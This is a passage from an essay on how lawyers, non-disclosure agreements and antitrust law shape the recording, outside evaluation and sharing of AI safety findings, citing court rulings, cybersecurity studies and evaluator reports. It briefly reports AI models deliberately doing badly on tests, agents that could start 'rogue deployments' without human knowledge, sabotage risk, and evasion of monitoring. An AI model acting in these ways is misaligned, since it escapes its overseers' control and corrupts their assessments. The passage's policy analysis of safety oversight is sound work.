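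In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He was "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*. Google's outside lawyers at first withheld tens of thousands of records as privileged, then handed them over after a second review found they weren't. Google also advised staff to avoid words such as "market share" and "dominance", and metaphors about war or sport. Mehta concluded that the company had trained its employees, "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence".

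Mehta imposed no sanctions, because they would not have changed his view of Google's liability, but he warned that Google might not be so lucky next time. Judge Brinkema also imposed no sanctions in 2025, when she found that Google had illegally monopolised advertising technology. She wrote that its misuse of privilege "may well be sanctionable", but that sanctions were unnecessary because the government had already won on the available evidence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*. A company lawyer who read only these two rulings might conclude that the practice risks little more than criticism from a judge.

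All these cases were about competition law, and none of the judges found that Google had given the same advice to people who test AI models. The advice to avoid certain words would do more damage in safety work. An engineer can describe a search engine without the word "dominance", which is close to a legal conclusion, but a tester who avoids "dangerous" and "failed" may be unable to state the main finding.

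The habit of copying lawyers on messages could spread to AI companies. It wouldn't make test results privileged, and it could delay repairs if the tester wrote to a lawyer instead of the engineer who could fix the fault. Thousands of needless privilege claims also make it harder for judges and opposing parties to find the legitimate ones.

### Meta's research on teenagers

While Google's training mostly affected how employees described their work, the dispute over Meta concerns whether lawyers changed the research itself. The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 over harm to young users of its platforms, and the two sides later fought over four internal documents dated between November 2022 and July 2023. When Meta employees wrote those documents, other plaintiffs were already suing the company over the same subject.

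Judge Yvonne Williams read the documents privately and described them in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued in October 2025. In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove the parts of their research that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use those parts. In the third, researchers discussed lawyers' efforts, prompted by the lawsuits, to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned legal advice on a presentation that researchers planned to give Meta's executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

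Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime, a fraud or, in Washington, some other serious misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice meant to obscure its liability, but said in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had in fact acted on the advice in order to commit misconduct. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

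In January 2026, two California courts, one federal and one state, reached the opposite conclusion from Williams about the same documents. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports the federal ruling, and the *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, 2026), which supports Meta, describes both. The federal judge had sworn statements from the employees denying that they had destroyed evidence, which Williams had declined to consider. The judge also noted that versions of the documents from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state judge held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice about the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

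Courts have not fully settled the matter since. In June a federal magistrate judge again refused to apply the exception but ordered Meta to produce more versions of a disputed slide deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). In July the District's appeals court declined to overturn Williams's orders. It would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). That standard is very hard to meet, so the decision doesn't show that the appeals judges agreed with her.

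The federal ruling in California deserves more weight on whether Meta destroyed evidence, because the judge there considered more evidence on that question. But Meta could have kept every draft and still weakened the research. If an earlier and a later version of a document both exist, somebody probably edited it, and an executive who saw only the later version would have known less about the danger.

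The California state ruling also exposes a gap in the law. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes a federal judge in the Meta litigation, who noted that courts have refused to protect advice to destroy evidence. Advice not to run a study does not involve destroying evidence, because the study has not produced any. A lawyer who wants to limit the evidence therefore takes less legal risk by intervening before the research begins, though this also deprives the public of the most information.

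The business groups make a fair point about routine advice. Lawyers commonly tell staff not to present one person's speculation as the company's conclusion, and not to write "this is negligence" in their notes. *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, a guide published by an association of company lawyers, recommends that writers who go beyond what they know make clear that they are giving an opinion. That makes a record more accurate, whereas telling a researcher to delete a result because an investigator might use it makes the record less accurate.

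An instruction isn't privileged just because a lawyer was involved. In a case that several states brought against Meta, the company tried to limit the testimony of a witness named Sattizahn. According to the Daily Journal, Judge Gonzalez Rogers said she would not enforce a claim of privilege over the fact that "a lawyer with a business hat on told him to change things".

Meta's case is about social media, but AI companies also employ researchers to study how their products affect users, some of whom are children. A lawyer at an AI company who reads these rulings can see that disclosure depends partly on which court hears the case, and may decide that it is safest not to start such studies.

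### How lawyers changed cybersecurity investigations

The best evidence on how these fears affect technical work comes from investigations of cyberattacks. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. They spoke to lawyers at 70 per cent of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber-insurers, and to investigators at 65 per cent of the comparable security firms. They took notes because recording made people uncomfortable, and later sent participants a summary of the findings to check.

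Lawyers often run the whole response to a cyberattack, although few of them are technical experts. One reason is that attorney-client privilege can extend to a security firm whose work helps a lawyer give legal advice. Work-product immunity also protects material prepared because someone expects a lawsuit.

A 2020 ruling against Capital One showed how unreliable these protections were. A breach the year before had exposed the data of 100 million of the bank's customers, and its law firm had directed Mandiant, a security company, to investigate and write a report. When customers sued, the bank tried to withhold the report, but a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over. The court found that the bank had commissioned the report mainly for business reasons and had not shown that the report would have been different without the prospect of a lawsuit.

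Many lawyers responded by having no report written. All 23 lawyers in the study said they didn't always encourage a final written report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One estimated that about 75 per cent of cases had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that fewer than 25 per cent did now. An investigator estimated that under 5 per cent of cases had a formal report, "because in such a report we would have to document all the screw ups".

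When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it. One lawyer asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want a report to state that a particular server was vulnerable. Each of the main tactics served a legal purpose but harmed security.

| What lawyers did | Why | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for no final report | Plaintiffs can't obtain a report that doesn't exist | Technical staff had nothing to consult later or to show managers when asking for money |
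| Left out recommendations | The client might follow three of nine and then suffer a breach that one of the others would have stopped | Advice passed by word of mouth, and lawyers made mistakes in relaying it |
| Hired investigators new to the client | The work looks more like legal help and less like ordinary business | Investigators had to learn the network in the middle of an emergency |
| Refused to give documents to insurers and regulators | Sharing them might end the privilege | Insurers learned less about which defences work |

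Lawyers were also more likely to allow a report when attackers had got past the client's good defences, and least likely to want one when the client had been careless. The companies with the most to learn were therefore the least likely to have a written report.

These precautions often guarded against lawsuits that were never filed. Schwarcz and colleagues cite studies showing that the vast majority of cyber incidents don't lead to litigation, and that few of the resulting lawsuits reach discovery. They suspect that some specialist law firms overstate the danger of litigation because doing so keeps them in charge of investigations. That is plausible, but the security firms that investigate incidents had their own interests too. Several lawyers complained that these firms pad their reports with recommendations to sell more services.

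Schwarcz and colleagues found much less effect on security work done before an attack, even though courts rarely treat it as privileged. Lawyers softened some assessments, and one told a security firm to leave a terrible report in draft. But most interviewees thought companies still tested their defences, because the benefits far outweighed the risk that a plaintiff would get hold of the results.

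An AI company's tests before release resemble that earlier security work, so the study gives some reason to expect that fear of lawsuits will distort investigations after an accident more than it distorts routine testing. But the comparison is imperfect because the AI company has a weaker selfish reason to keep testing. A company that skips security tests may well suffer the attack itself, while much of the harm from an unsafe chatbot falls on other people.

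The study can't establish how common these practices are, a limitation the paper acknowledges. It relied on what people chose to tell interviewers, left out in-house lawyers, and didn't compare later breaches at companies with and without written reports. But the lawyers had little reason to invent stories about suppressing reports, and investigators who worked with them described the same practices.

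### Keeping the facts apart from the legal advice

An AI company can avoid some of these problems by keeping its factual safety record separate from its lawyers' advice. The retailer Target ran two investigations after its 2013 data breach. Payment card rules required one, which the plaintiffs could obtain. The other was for Target's lawyers, and a court agreed that it was privileged. But none of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed recommended running two investigations just to protect privilege, and several called it too expensive.

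An AI company doesn't need two investigations. It can keep one factual record, and its lawyers can write a separate memo about what the facts mean in law. For the invented chatbot, the factual record might read:

> In 200 conversations with a user claiming to be 14 and asking about self-harm, the model gave 12 dangerous answers. The tester thought that launching it unchanged would be likely to injure a child. On 14 March, the head of product decided to delay the launch, fix the model, and retest it with 5,000 conversations.

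The memo would cover questions such as whether the company has to notify a regulator. The engineers wouldn't need it to fix the chatbot, and the family's lawyers normally couldn't get it.

The record marks the tester's opinion as an opinion, which addresses the lawyers' legitimate concern and keeps the warning. It also shows how the company responded. If managers had decided to launch anyway, they would have had to record that decision and their reasons. Good reasons might persuade a jury that the managers took reasonable care. If the managers had no good reasons they were willing to write down, they should have delayed the launch.

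Separating the two won't help a company that ignores its testers, because the family can still obtain the record. Such a company may prefer to make the whole process look like legal work, for example by hiring a law firm to review its safety work. Homewood and colleagues note that privilege can protect a law firm's findings in many places, but that law firms probably lack the expertise to evaluate advanced AI systems. A company that chose a law firm mainly for the privilege would repeat the mistake of the companies that hired unfamiliar investigators after a cyberattack.

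### A privilege for safety reports

Lawmakers could also make some safety reports privileged whether or not a lawyer was involved. American law already does this for certain reports that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, which study medical errors. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, so an injured patient can still find out what treatment the hospital gave.

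Schwarcz and colleagues propose something similar for cyberattacks. Their privilege would begin with the breach, so a company wouldn't have to put a lawyer in charge to get it. It would cover messages among the company's technical staff, and the company could share its reports with insurers and regulators without losing the protection. They also suggest a rule of evidence modelled on one that encourages repairs after accidents. Under the existing rule, a plaintiff can't use a company's later repair to prove that it had been negligent.

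In return, companies would have to disclose standard facts about serious breaches. In the most ambitious version of the proposal, independent providers or automatic tools would preserve server logs and other raw evidence. Investigators could write candidly about what went wrong, and victims who sued could still obtain the underlying data.

The objection to a privilege is that victims may need the candid part as evidence. In the chatbot example, the logs would show 12 dangerous answers, but only the email would prove that someone told the company a child would get hurt. If a privilege covered that email, the company could admit to the 12 answers and argue that nobody had understood their importance. The family might lose, and other companies would have less reason to listen to their testers.

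This objection is decisive against a privilege for warnings written before release. For a similar reason, Schwarcz and colleagues reject earlier proposals to protect security work done before a breach. They found little sign that fear of disclosure was stopping that work, so a privilege would have hidden evidence from plaintiffs and regulators for little gain. Nobody has done comparable research at AI companies. If interviews there showed that testers routinely avoid writing warnings down, the case for protecting some written warnings would be stronger, although victims would still need another way to prove what the company knew.

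The case for a privilege is stronger after an accident, because the warnings and the decision to launch are already on record and the victim's family can use them. A privilege limited to the later analysis would let engineers ask bluntly why their tests missed a danger or why managers overruled them. The law would have to define which accidents start the privilege and exclude every document written before the accident. Otherwise, companies would soon claim that most of their safety work was about an accident. The privilege also should not cover any later decision to keep selling the product unchanged, since that decision could injure someone else.

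### Penalties for a missing record

Legal protection gives companies a reason to write risks down, but a company that would rather not know about them can still choose not to. American courts can already penalise a party that loses electronic evidence it should have preserved for a lawsuit. In serious cases, a court can presume that the missing material was unfavourable. These penalties don't apply if the company never wrote the warning or ran the test in the first place.

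A law could close part of this gap by requiring developers to record certain tests and keep the results for a fixed number of years. If a developer had no record, a court could presume that the test would have revealed the danger. Suppose a record of a dangerous result would add $10 million to what a company pays in a lawsuit. Today the company saves that money by having no record. Under the presumption, it would pay about the same either way, so it would gain nothing by leaving the result unrecorded. A company whose tests went well would also have a strong reason to keep the results.

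The presumption should apply only to tests that the law or the company's own published framework specifies in advance. Otherwise a plaintiff could always think of another test after the accident, and the company would have to defend not having run it. Small developers would also need a shorter list of tests than large ones, because testing and keeping records cost a small company nearly as much as a large one.

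Companies could still comply by keeping bland records. The payment card industry deals with this by requiring a certified investigator to examine breaches of card data and share the findings with the industry's standards council, so the breached company doesn't control the account. AI developers can get some of the same benefit from software that automatically saves each safety test with its date, model version and result. They can also turn off automatic deletion in the chat channels where staff discuss those tests. A frightened tester would still avoid writing a blunt email, but the 12 dangerous answers would be on record even if the tester called them "some responses".

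## Letting outside evaluators test models and publish what they find

Safety records help the public only if someone outside the company can check them or repeat the tests. Outside evaluators are organisations that do this by testing a company's models or reviewing its safety practices. They usually need the company's permission to start, and often need it again to publish.

In 2024 Barnes told Filan that METR was not auditing the leading AI companies, though some people believed it already was. METR had worked with the companies under NDAs, and no law or industry standard obliged a company to give it access. Barnes compared METR to the people who measure the air quality in a chicken barn, as opposed to those who write angry letters about it. But METR had no power to disclose what it learned, and could only ask the companies afterwards for permission to publish research connected with its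 work with them.

### How a true report can mislead

An evaluator might spend three weeks testing whether a new model can break into computer networks, then publish a report in which every sentence is true. The evaluator's agreement with the developer could still make the report misleading, as these six examples show.

| Term of the agreement | True sentence in the report | What readers don't learn |
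|---|---|---|
| Access | "The model didn't break into any of our 20 test networks." | The evaluator had only the public version, which refuses to try |
| Confidentiality | "The public version failed all ten tests." | With its safeguards off, the model passed six of them |
| Company review | "The model showed some ability to break into networks." | The draft gave the figure, which was 7 in 20 |
| Redaction | "It needed human help in most cases." | A deleted passage described three cases in which it didn't |
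| Timing | "The version we tested in March was no better than the last one." | The company approved the report in June, after launching a stronger version |
| Announcement | "Outside experts tested the model before release." | Another evaluator asked for access and the company refused |

Companies differ in how much access they give. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), evaluators by default get the models and information that the company plans to make public, and they get more when a test requires it. Before GPT-5 came out, groups testing for cyberattack and biological risks tried versions with and without safeguards. Several others could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which may reveal that it is deliberately doing badly on a test. An evaluator with only the public version learns mostly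 about the safeguards, which someone who steals the model may be able to remove.

The software a model is tested with also affects its results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Models now do much of their work as agents that use tools, and an agent tested without its usual tools will look weaker than it is. A report should therefore describe the access evaluators had when they produced each result. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, makes the general case for this kind of disclosure, which helps readers interpret a result and other evaluators repeat it.

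OpenAI also published excerpts from its evaluators' contracts, which is more than most companies have done. The excerpts are only examples, so a particular evaluator's terms may differ. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's work for OpenAI, and the terms of the agreement. The evaluator may use its results in non-commercial research, but needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing. The excerpts contain no deadline for OpenAI's answer.

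One excerpt makes an exception for research on the generally available version of an OpenAI model. It doesn't cover results from versions that were never generally available, such as a model without safeguards, though those results may be the most useful for judging the danger. Such information stops being confidential after two years unless it is a trade secret, but by then OpenAI will probably have replaced the model several times.

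Evaluators also need to keep some things secret, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues. If a company can see the test questions, it might train its next model on them, perhaps by accident, and the test would then measure what the model had memorized. OpenAI says it offers testers "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it doesn't keep what they send to the model.

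Sometimes the public doesn't even learn who did the testing. The Future of Life Institute's (2025) survey let AI companies answer that they had commissioned outside tests but preferred not to name the testers. OpenAI named some, including METR, Apollo Research, and the American and British government institutes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies sometimes mention evaluators only in general terms, which makes it hard to follow up with the evaluators.

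Refusals to allow outside testing are even harder to see. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company free to decide against one. An evaluator that a company turns away may also know the company's secrets from an earlier job, and may be unsure whether it can mention the refusal.

If evaluators need a company's approval to publish, the company can choose which of their reports appear. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of four evaluators independently has a 50 per cent chance of noticing. The chance that at least one of them misses the danger is 94 per cent (1 − 0.5⁴). The company could then approve that evaluator's report and withhold the others, so that the public sees only a sincere, independent report that the model is safe. An approval clause makes this possible even if nobody at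 the company intends it.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

METR began telling readers about its terms. In a note at the top of its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it disclosed that it had worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. Seven months later METR (2026) printed the same note above its results for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore still had much the same power to approve these reports as Barnes had described in 2024, but readers could now take it into account.

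OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Lawyers can check confidentiality and engineers can check facts, but it is less clear why communications staff need to approve the text. They may only be coordinating an announcement. If they also edit the text, they can soften a warning one word at a time, as reviewers have done with companies' own papers.

METR has had more freedom when reviewing a company's arguments about risk. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly criticised a later Anthropic report, which had concluded that AI automating research and development posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report's evidence alone,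 but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. Publishing this criticism alongside its agreement would have been harder for an evaluator without real independence.

The largest change came in a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. They could decide what non-public information of theirs METR disclosed, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft as a courtesy a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

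METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents lacked the means to make these deployments hard to stop. A communications department would probably not have chosen to report that the agents could start them.

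METR disclosed weaknesses in the arrangement. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced these choices. One reader's comment that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation" seems right.

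This dependence comes mainly from the need for access, which is much harder to replace than money. METR refuses payment for its evaluations but accepts free access and computing credits, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Of the 15 evaluation reports METR lists, 12 were done in partnership with the developers. The other three were on Chinese models that anyone can download, so METR didn't need permission to test them.

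Most evaluators' terms are less visible than METR's. Brundage and colleagues describe most contracts as bespoke and confidential, and say that even regulators rarely see the terms. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming and deception, published its report on OpenAI's o1 after OpenAI had reviewed it for confidentiality and accuracy. The British government's AI Security Institute also tests models before release. It considers the science too immature for an evaluation to certify that a model is safe, so a company shouldn't present the institute's testing as proof that its model is safe.

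### FrontierMath and its unnamed sponsor

A contract can also hide who paid for a test. The research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. Models such as GPT-4 solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. In December OpenAI announced o3, which scored just over 25 per cent. It then emerged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported that some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known about OpenAI's connection to it.

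Epoch gave its account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. Epoch asked before the November launch and received permission ahead of the o3 announcement.

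The FrontierMath problems were unpublished, but OpenAI owned them. Epoch thanked OpenAI in a version of its paper dated 20 December, but didn't yet explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. As *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out, the news site Ars Technica had written that the questions "remain unpublished so that AI companies can't train against it".

Epoch didn't name OpenAI publicly because of the contract, but by Epoch's own account the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Many contributors didn't know that. Epoch accepted that it should have told them more systematically, and its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. Mathematicians who would rather not help an AI company measure its progress could have declined if they had known that one was paying.

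OpenAI owns the problems, but that doesn't mean it trained o3 on them. The 50 held-back solutions allow a rough test of whether it did. A model that really solves 25 per cent of such problems would get five or fewer of the 50 right less than 1 per cent of the time. A score that low would suggest that access to the other solutions had helped, provided the 50 problems were no harder than the rest. But the same model would get ten or fewer right about a quarter of the time, so a smaller advantage could easily go unnoticed. Epoch was still finalising the set when it published its account, which was too late to check the December announcement.

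### Researchers with no contract

Most evaluators have only the same access as any customer. They don't need approval to publish, but they have to accept the company's terms of service, which safety research often breaks. For example, to test whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, an evaluator has to ask it for instructions.

The company can respond by suspending the account or, in principle, by suing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. It also reports that some researchers choose milder attacks to study, or share their most sensitive findings only with close contacts. Many believe that knowing someone at OpenAI helps them get into its access programmes. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues,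 so it can't show how common the problem is.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two safe harbours, which are promises that a company won't punish conduct that meets stated conditions. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from legal action if it followed the company's rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect the researcher's account from suspension. Researchers need both because a company can end a project by closing an account, without going to court.

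A researcher and a criminal may send the same message. If a company restored the account of everyone who claimed to be doing research, many people would make that claim falsely. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted universities or non-profits decide whose accounts to authorise. Alternatively, the company could suspend accounts as usual and offer a transparent appeal. This would suit researchers without an institution, but the suspension would interrupt their work.

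The US Justice Department advises prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts, and the department's definition covers security flaws but not other dangerous behaviour, such as a model encouraging self-harm. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues urged governments and developers to introduce safe harbours for AI research. The protection would depend on following good practice, so that it wouldn't excuse people who caused harm.

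The conditions of a safe harbour could also bring back the problem of company approval. If the rules for reporting flaws let the company postpone publication indefinitely, independent researchers would be little better off than evaluators under an NDA. A fixed delay, such as 90 days, would give the company time to repair most flaws and then let the researcher publish even if some remained unrepaired.

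### Auditing AI companies

Brundage, who left OpenAI partly because publishing there was difficult, now works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes auditing. He and his colleagues describe four levels of audit and want auditors to examine whole companies, including their security, their internal use of AI and how they make safety decisions.

| Level | What the auditor does | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
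| 1 | Tests one system for weeks or a few months, relying heavily on the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Spends months interviewing staff, reading internal records and repeating some of the company's tests | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Monitors the company for years and can examine anything | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Checks continuously, with methods meant to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

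They recommend level 1 audits for every developer near the frontier and, soon, level 2 audits for the most advanced. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. Even a level 2 audit depends on the company not actively deceiving the auditor, and staff who fear lawsuits may withhold information in interviews.

To protect secrets, auditors could work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, and the company could show the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under similar controls. In return, the company shouldn't watch the auditors' tests, or keep or train on their questions without consent. It could correct factual errors in a draft, but the record would include its objections and the auditors' response.

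A lead auditor shouldn't own shares in the company, and people moving between auditors and AI companies should wait before working on related audits. Payment shouldn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues don't think that is enough, because an auditor may still expect to lose the next job if its report is harsh. They want research into ways to pay auditors without relying on the company being audited. This wouldn't solve METR's problem, because an unpaid evaluator can still lose access.

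They are more forceful about refused access, arguing that if a company withholds something without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards allow. An auditor who asks for records of a promised test and doesn't get them could report that it found no reason to believe the test took place. Withholding records would then hurt the company, provided that the contract lets the auditor publish the refusal. AEF-1, a new standard that METR (2025) staff helped to develop, addresses part of the problem by covering disclosure of the evaluator's identity, its access and any limits on publication.

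Staff from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might do these audits helped write the paper, so they have an interest in there being more audits. But the proposals would also bind auditors, and include an independent body that could inspect their work and take away their accreditation.

### When a redaction is acceptable

Companies have good reasons to remove some passages from an evaluator's report. Publishing a working attack method is hazardous, and UK AISI and its counterparts abroad completed guidance in 2026 that allows selective disclosure of such details. A description of a company's monitoring system could help someone evade it. Companies will also show evaluators more if they know they can keep trade secrets out of the published report, so a ban on redactions might leave evaluators knowing less.

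Recent security failures strengthen the case for controlling what evaluators hold and how they run tests, but they don't justify controlling what evaluators conclude. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI described incidents in outside testers' environments, including one in which a configuration error let models reach the public internet.

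A good test of a redaction is whether the removed text would change the conclusion. The evaluator should read the full version, make that judgment and publish it. For example, a company could delete the commands a model used to break into computer networks without changing the finding that it broke into 7 of 20. If the company also deleted that figure, readers couldn't judge the danger, and the evaluator should say so.

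METR has come close to this practice. Sato, writing for METR, listed what METR had removed from its GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said that none of the removals affected METR's conclusions or tone. METR (2026) also read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons Anthropic gave for them.

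The test still depends on the evaluator's judgement. In the four-company pilot, METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. A count of the removed passages, with a brief description of each, would show readers how much was left out.

Evidence can also go missing without any redaction. In an updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR didn't assess whether it was appropriate to leave out non-public evidence that the report had never included. A black bar at least tells readers that something is missing. An evaluator should therefore list what it asked for and didn't receive, along with the redactions:

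> The company removed four passages describing attack methods. We read them all, and they do not change our conclusions. The company refused our request for its own test results, so we cannot tell whether our tests missed a danger it had already found.

Before testing begins, the contract should guarantee the evaluator's right to publish such a statement. A company that decides after seeing the results could refuse because they are unfavorable.

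## Sharing safety information with other companies and governments

Some safety information is too hazardous to publish but very useful to a few recipients. Suppose a researcher at one AI company finds a string of text that bypasses its model's safeguards and may also work on other companies' models. The researcher should send it privately to the people who can fix those models, but those people work for competitors, which gives the company's lawyers another reason to refuse to let the researcher share it.

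### Why lawyers worry when competitors talk

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat the worst of these, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Violations can be crimes, and private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses.

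Exchanging information is not illegal in itself. It becomes risky when it helps rivals predict each other's prices or plans, or when a court could take it as evidence of a hidden agreement.

| What one company tells another | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| "This prompt gets past our filter. Check yours." | Low, because both companies go on competing as before |
| "Our filter misses 12 attacks in 100. What about yours?" | Usually low, and lower still if a third party collects the figures |
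| "We're launching in March at $20 a month." | High, because it reveals a future price and date |
| "We'll wait until June if you do." | Very high, because it is an agreement to delay a product |

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such information is usually technical, and rivals can learn little about prices from it. A lawyer who cites antitrust law to block the first message in the table is therefore probably being too cautious.

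An agreement to delay a product is much harder to defend under antitrust law, even if everyone involved wants to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic has described a meaningful pause as one in which several leading developers agree to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others have stopped. Those features would make a pause work, but they also make it look more like a cartel. Lawfare pointed out that such a pause might violate antitrust law because it would be a detailed agreement among direct competitors about when to bring products to market.

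In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers despite the society's safety motive. The society had forbidden its members to discuss prices with a client who had not yet chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger.

In a similar claim, four consumers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. They argue that a slowdown would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario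 Amodei, had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

These are only allegations, and they concern the pace of development, not reports of vulnerabilities. But a cautious lawyer may conclude that executives shouldn't even ask in public whether a safety conversation is legal. That would be a bad result, since a careful company should ask before having one.

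Companies can privately ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would currently challenge a proposed plan. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about a coordinated slowdown. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance of this kind would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The same expert wanted "prompt (!)" answers from the agencies. Speed is especially important when the information concerns a vulnerability that attackers may soon find.

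Some members of Congress want to change the law. In the U.S. House of Representatives, Representative Latta offered *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which has one clause to exempt good-faith exchanges of information about AI security risks and another for coordinating delay. In July 2026, Senators Schiff and Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which deals with antitrust law and the sharing of information about risks from advanced models. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

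AI companies have also asked for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The worry is that established companies would use the exemption to protect themselves from new competitors. This is a serious objection to an exemption for delay, but it hardly applies to one for sending a rival a bug report. Congress could pass Latta's first clause without the second.

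### The Frontier Model Forum

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the AI industry, signed an agreement to share some safety information with one another. The forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The list does not include SpaceXAI or the Chinese developers, so a warning sent through the forum will not reach every company whose models may have the same weakness.

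A single agreement saves a lot of negotiation. If each pair of members needed its own contract, six companies would have to negotiate 15 of them, each with two legal departments. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the forum spent a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on the scope and the legal protections. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

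- weaknesses in models, such as ways past their safeguards
- threats, such as a group trying to steal or tamper with a model
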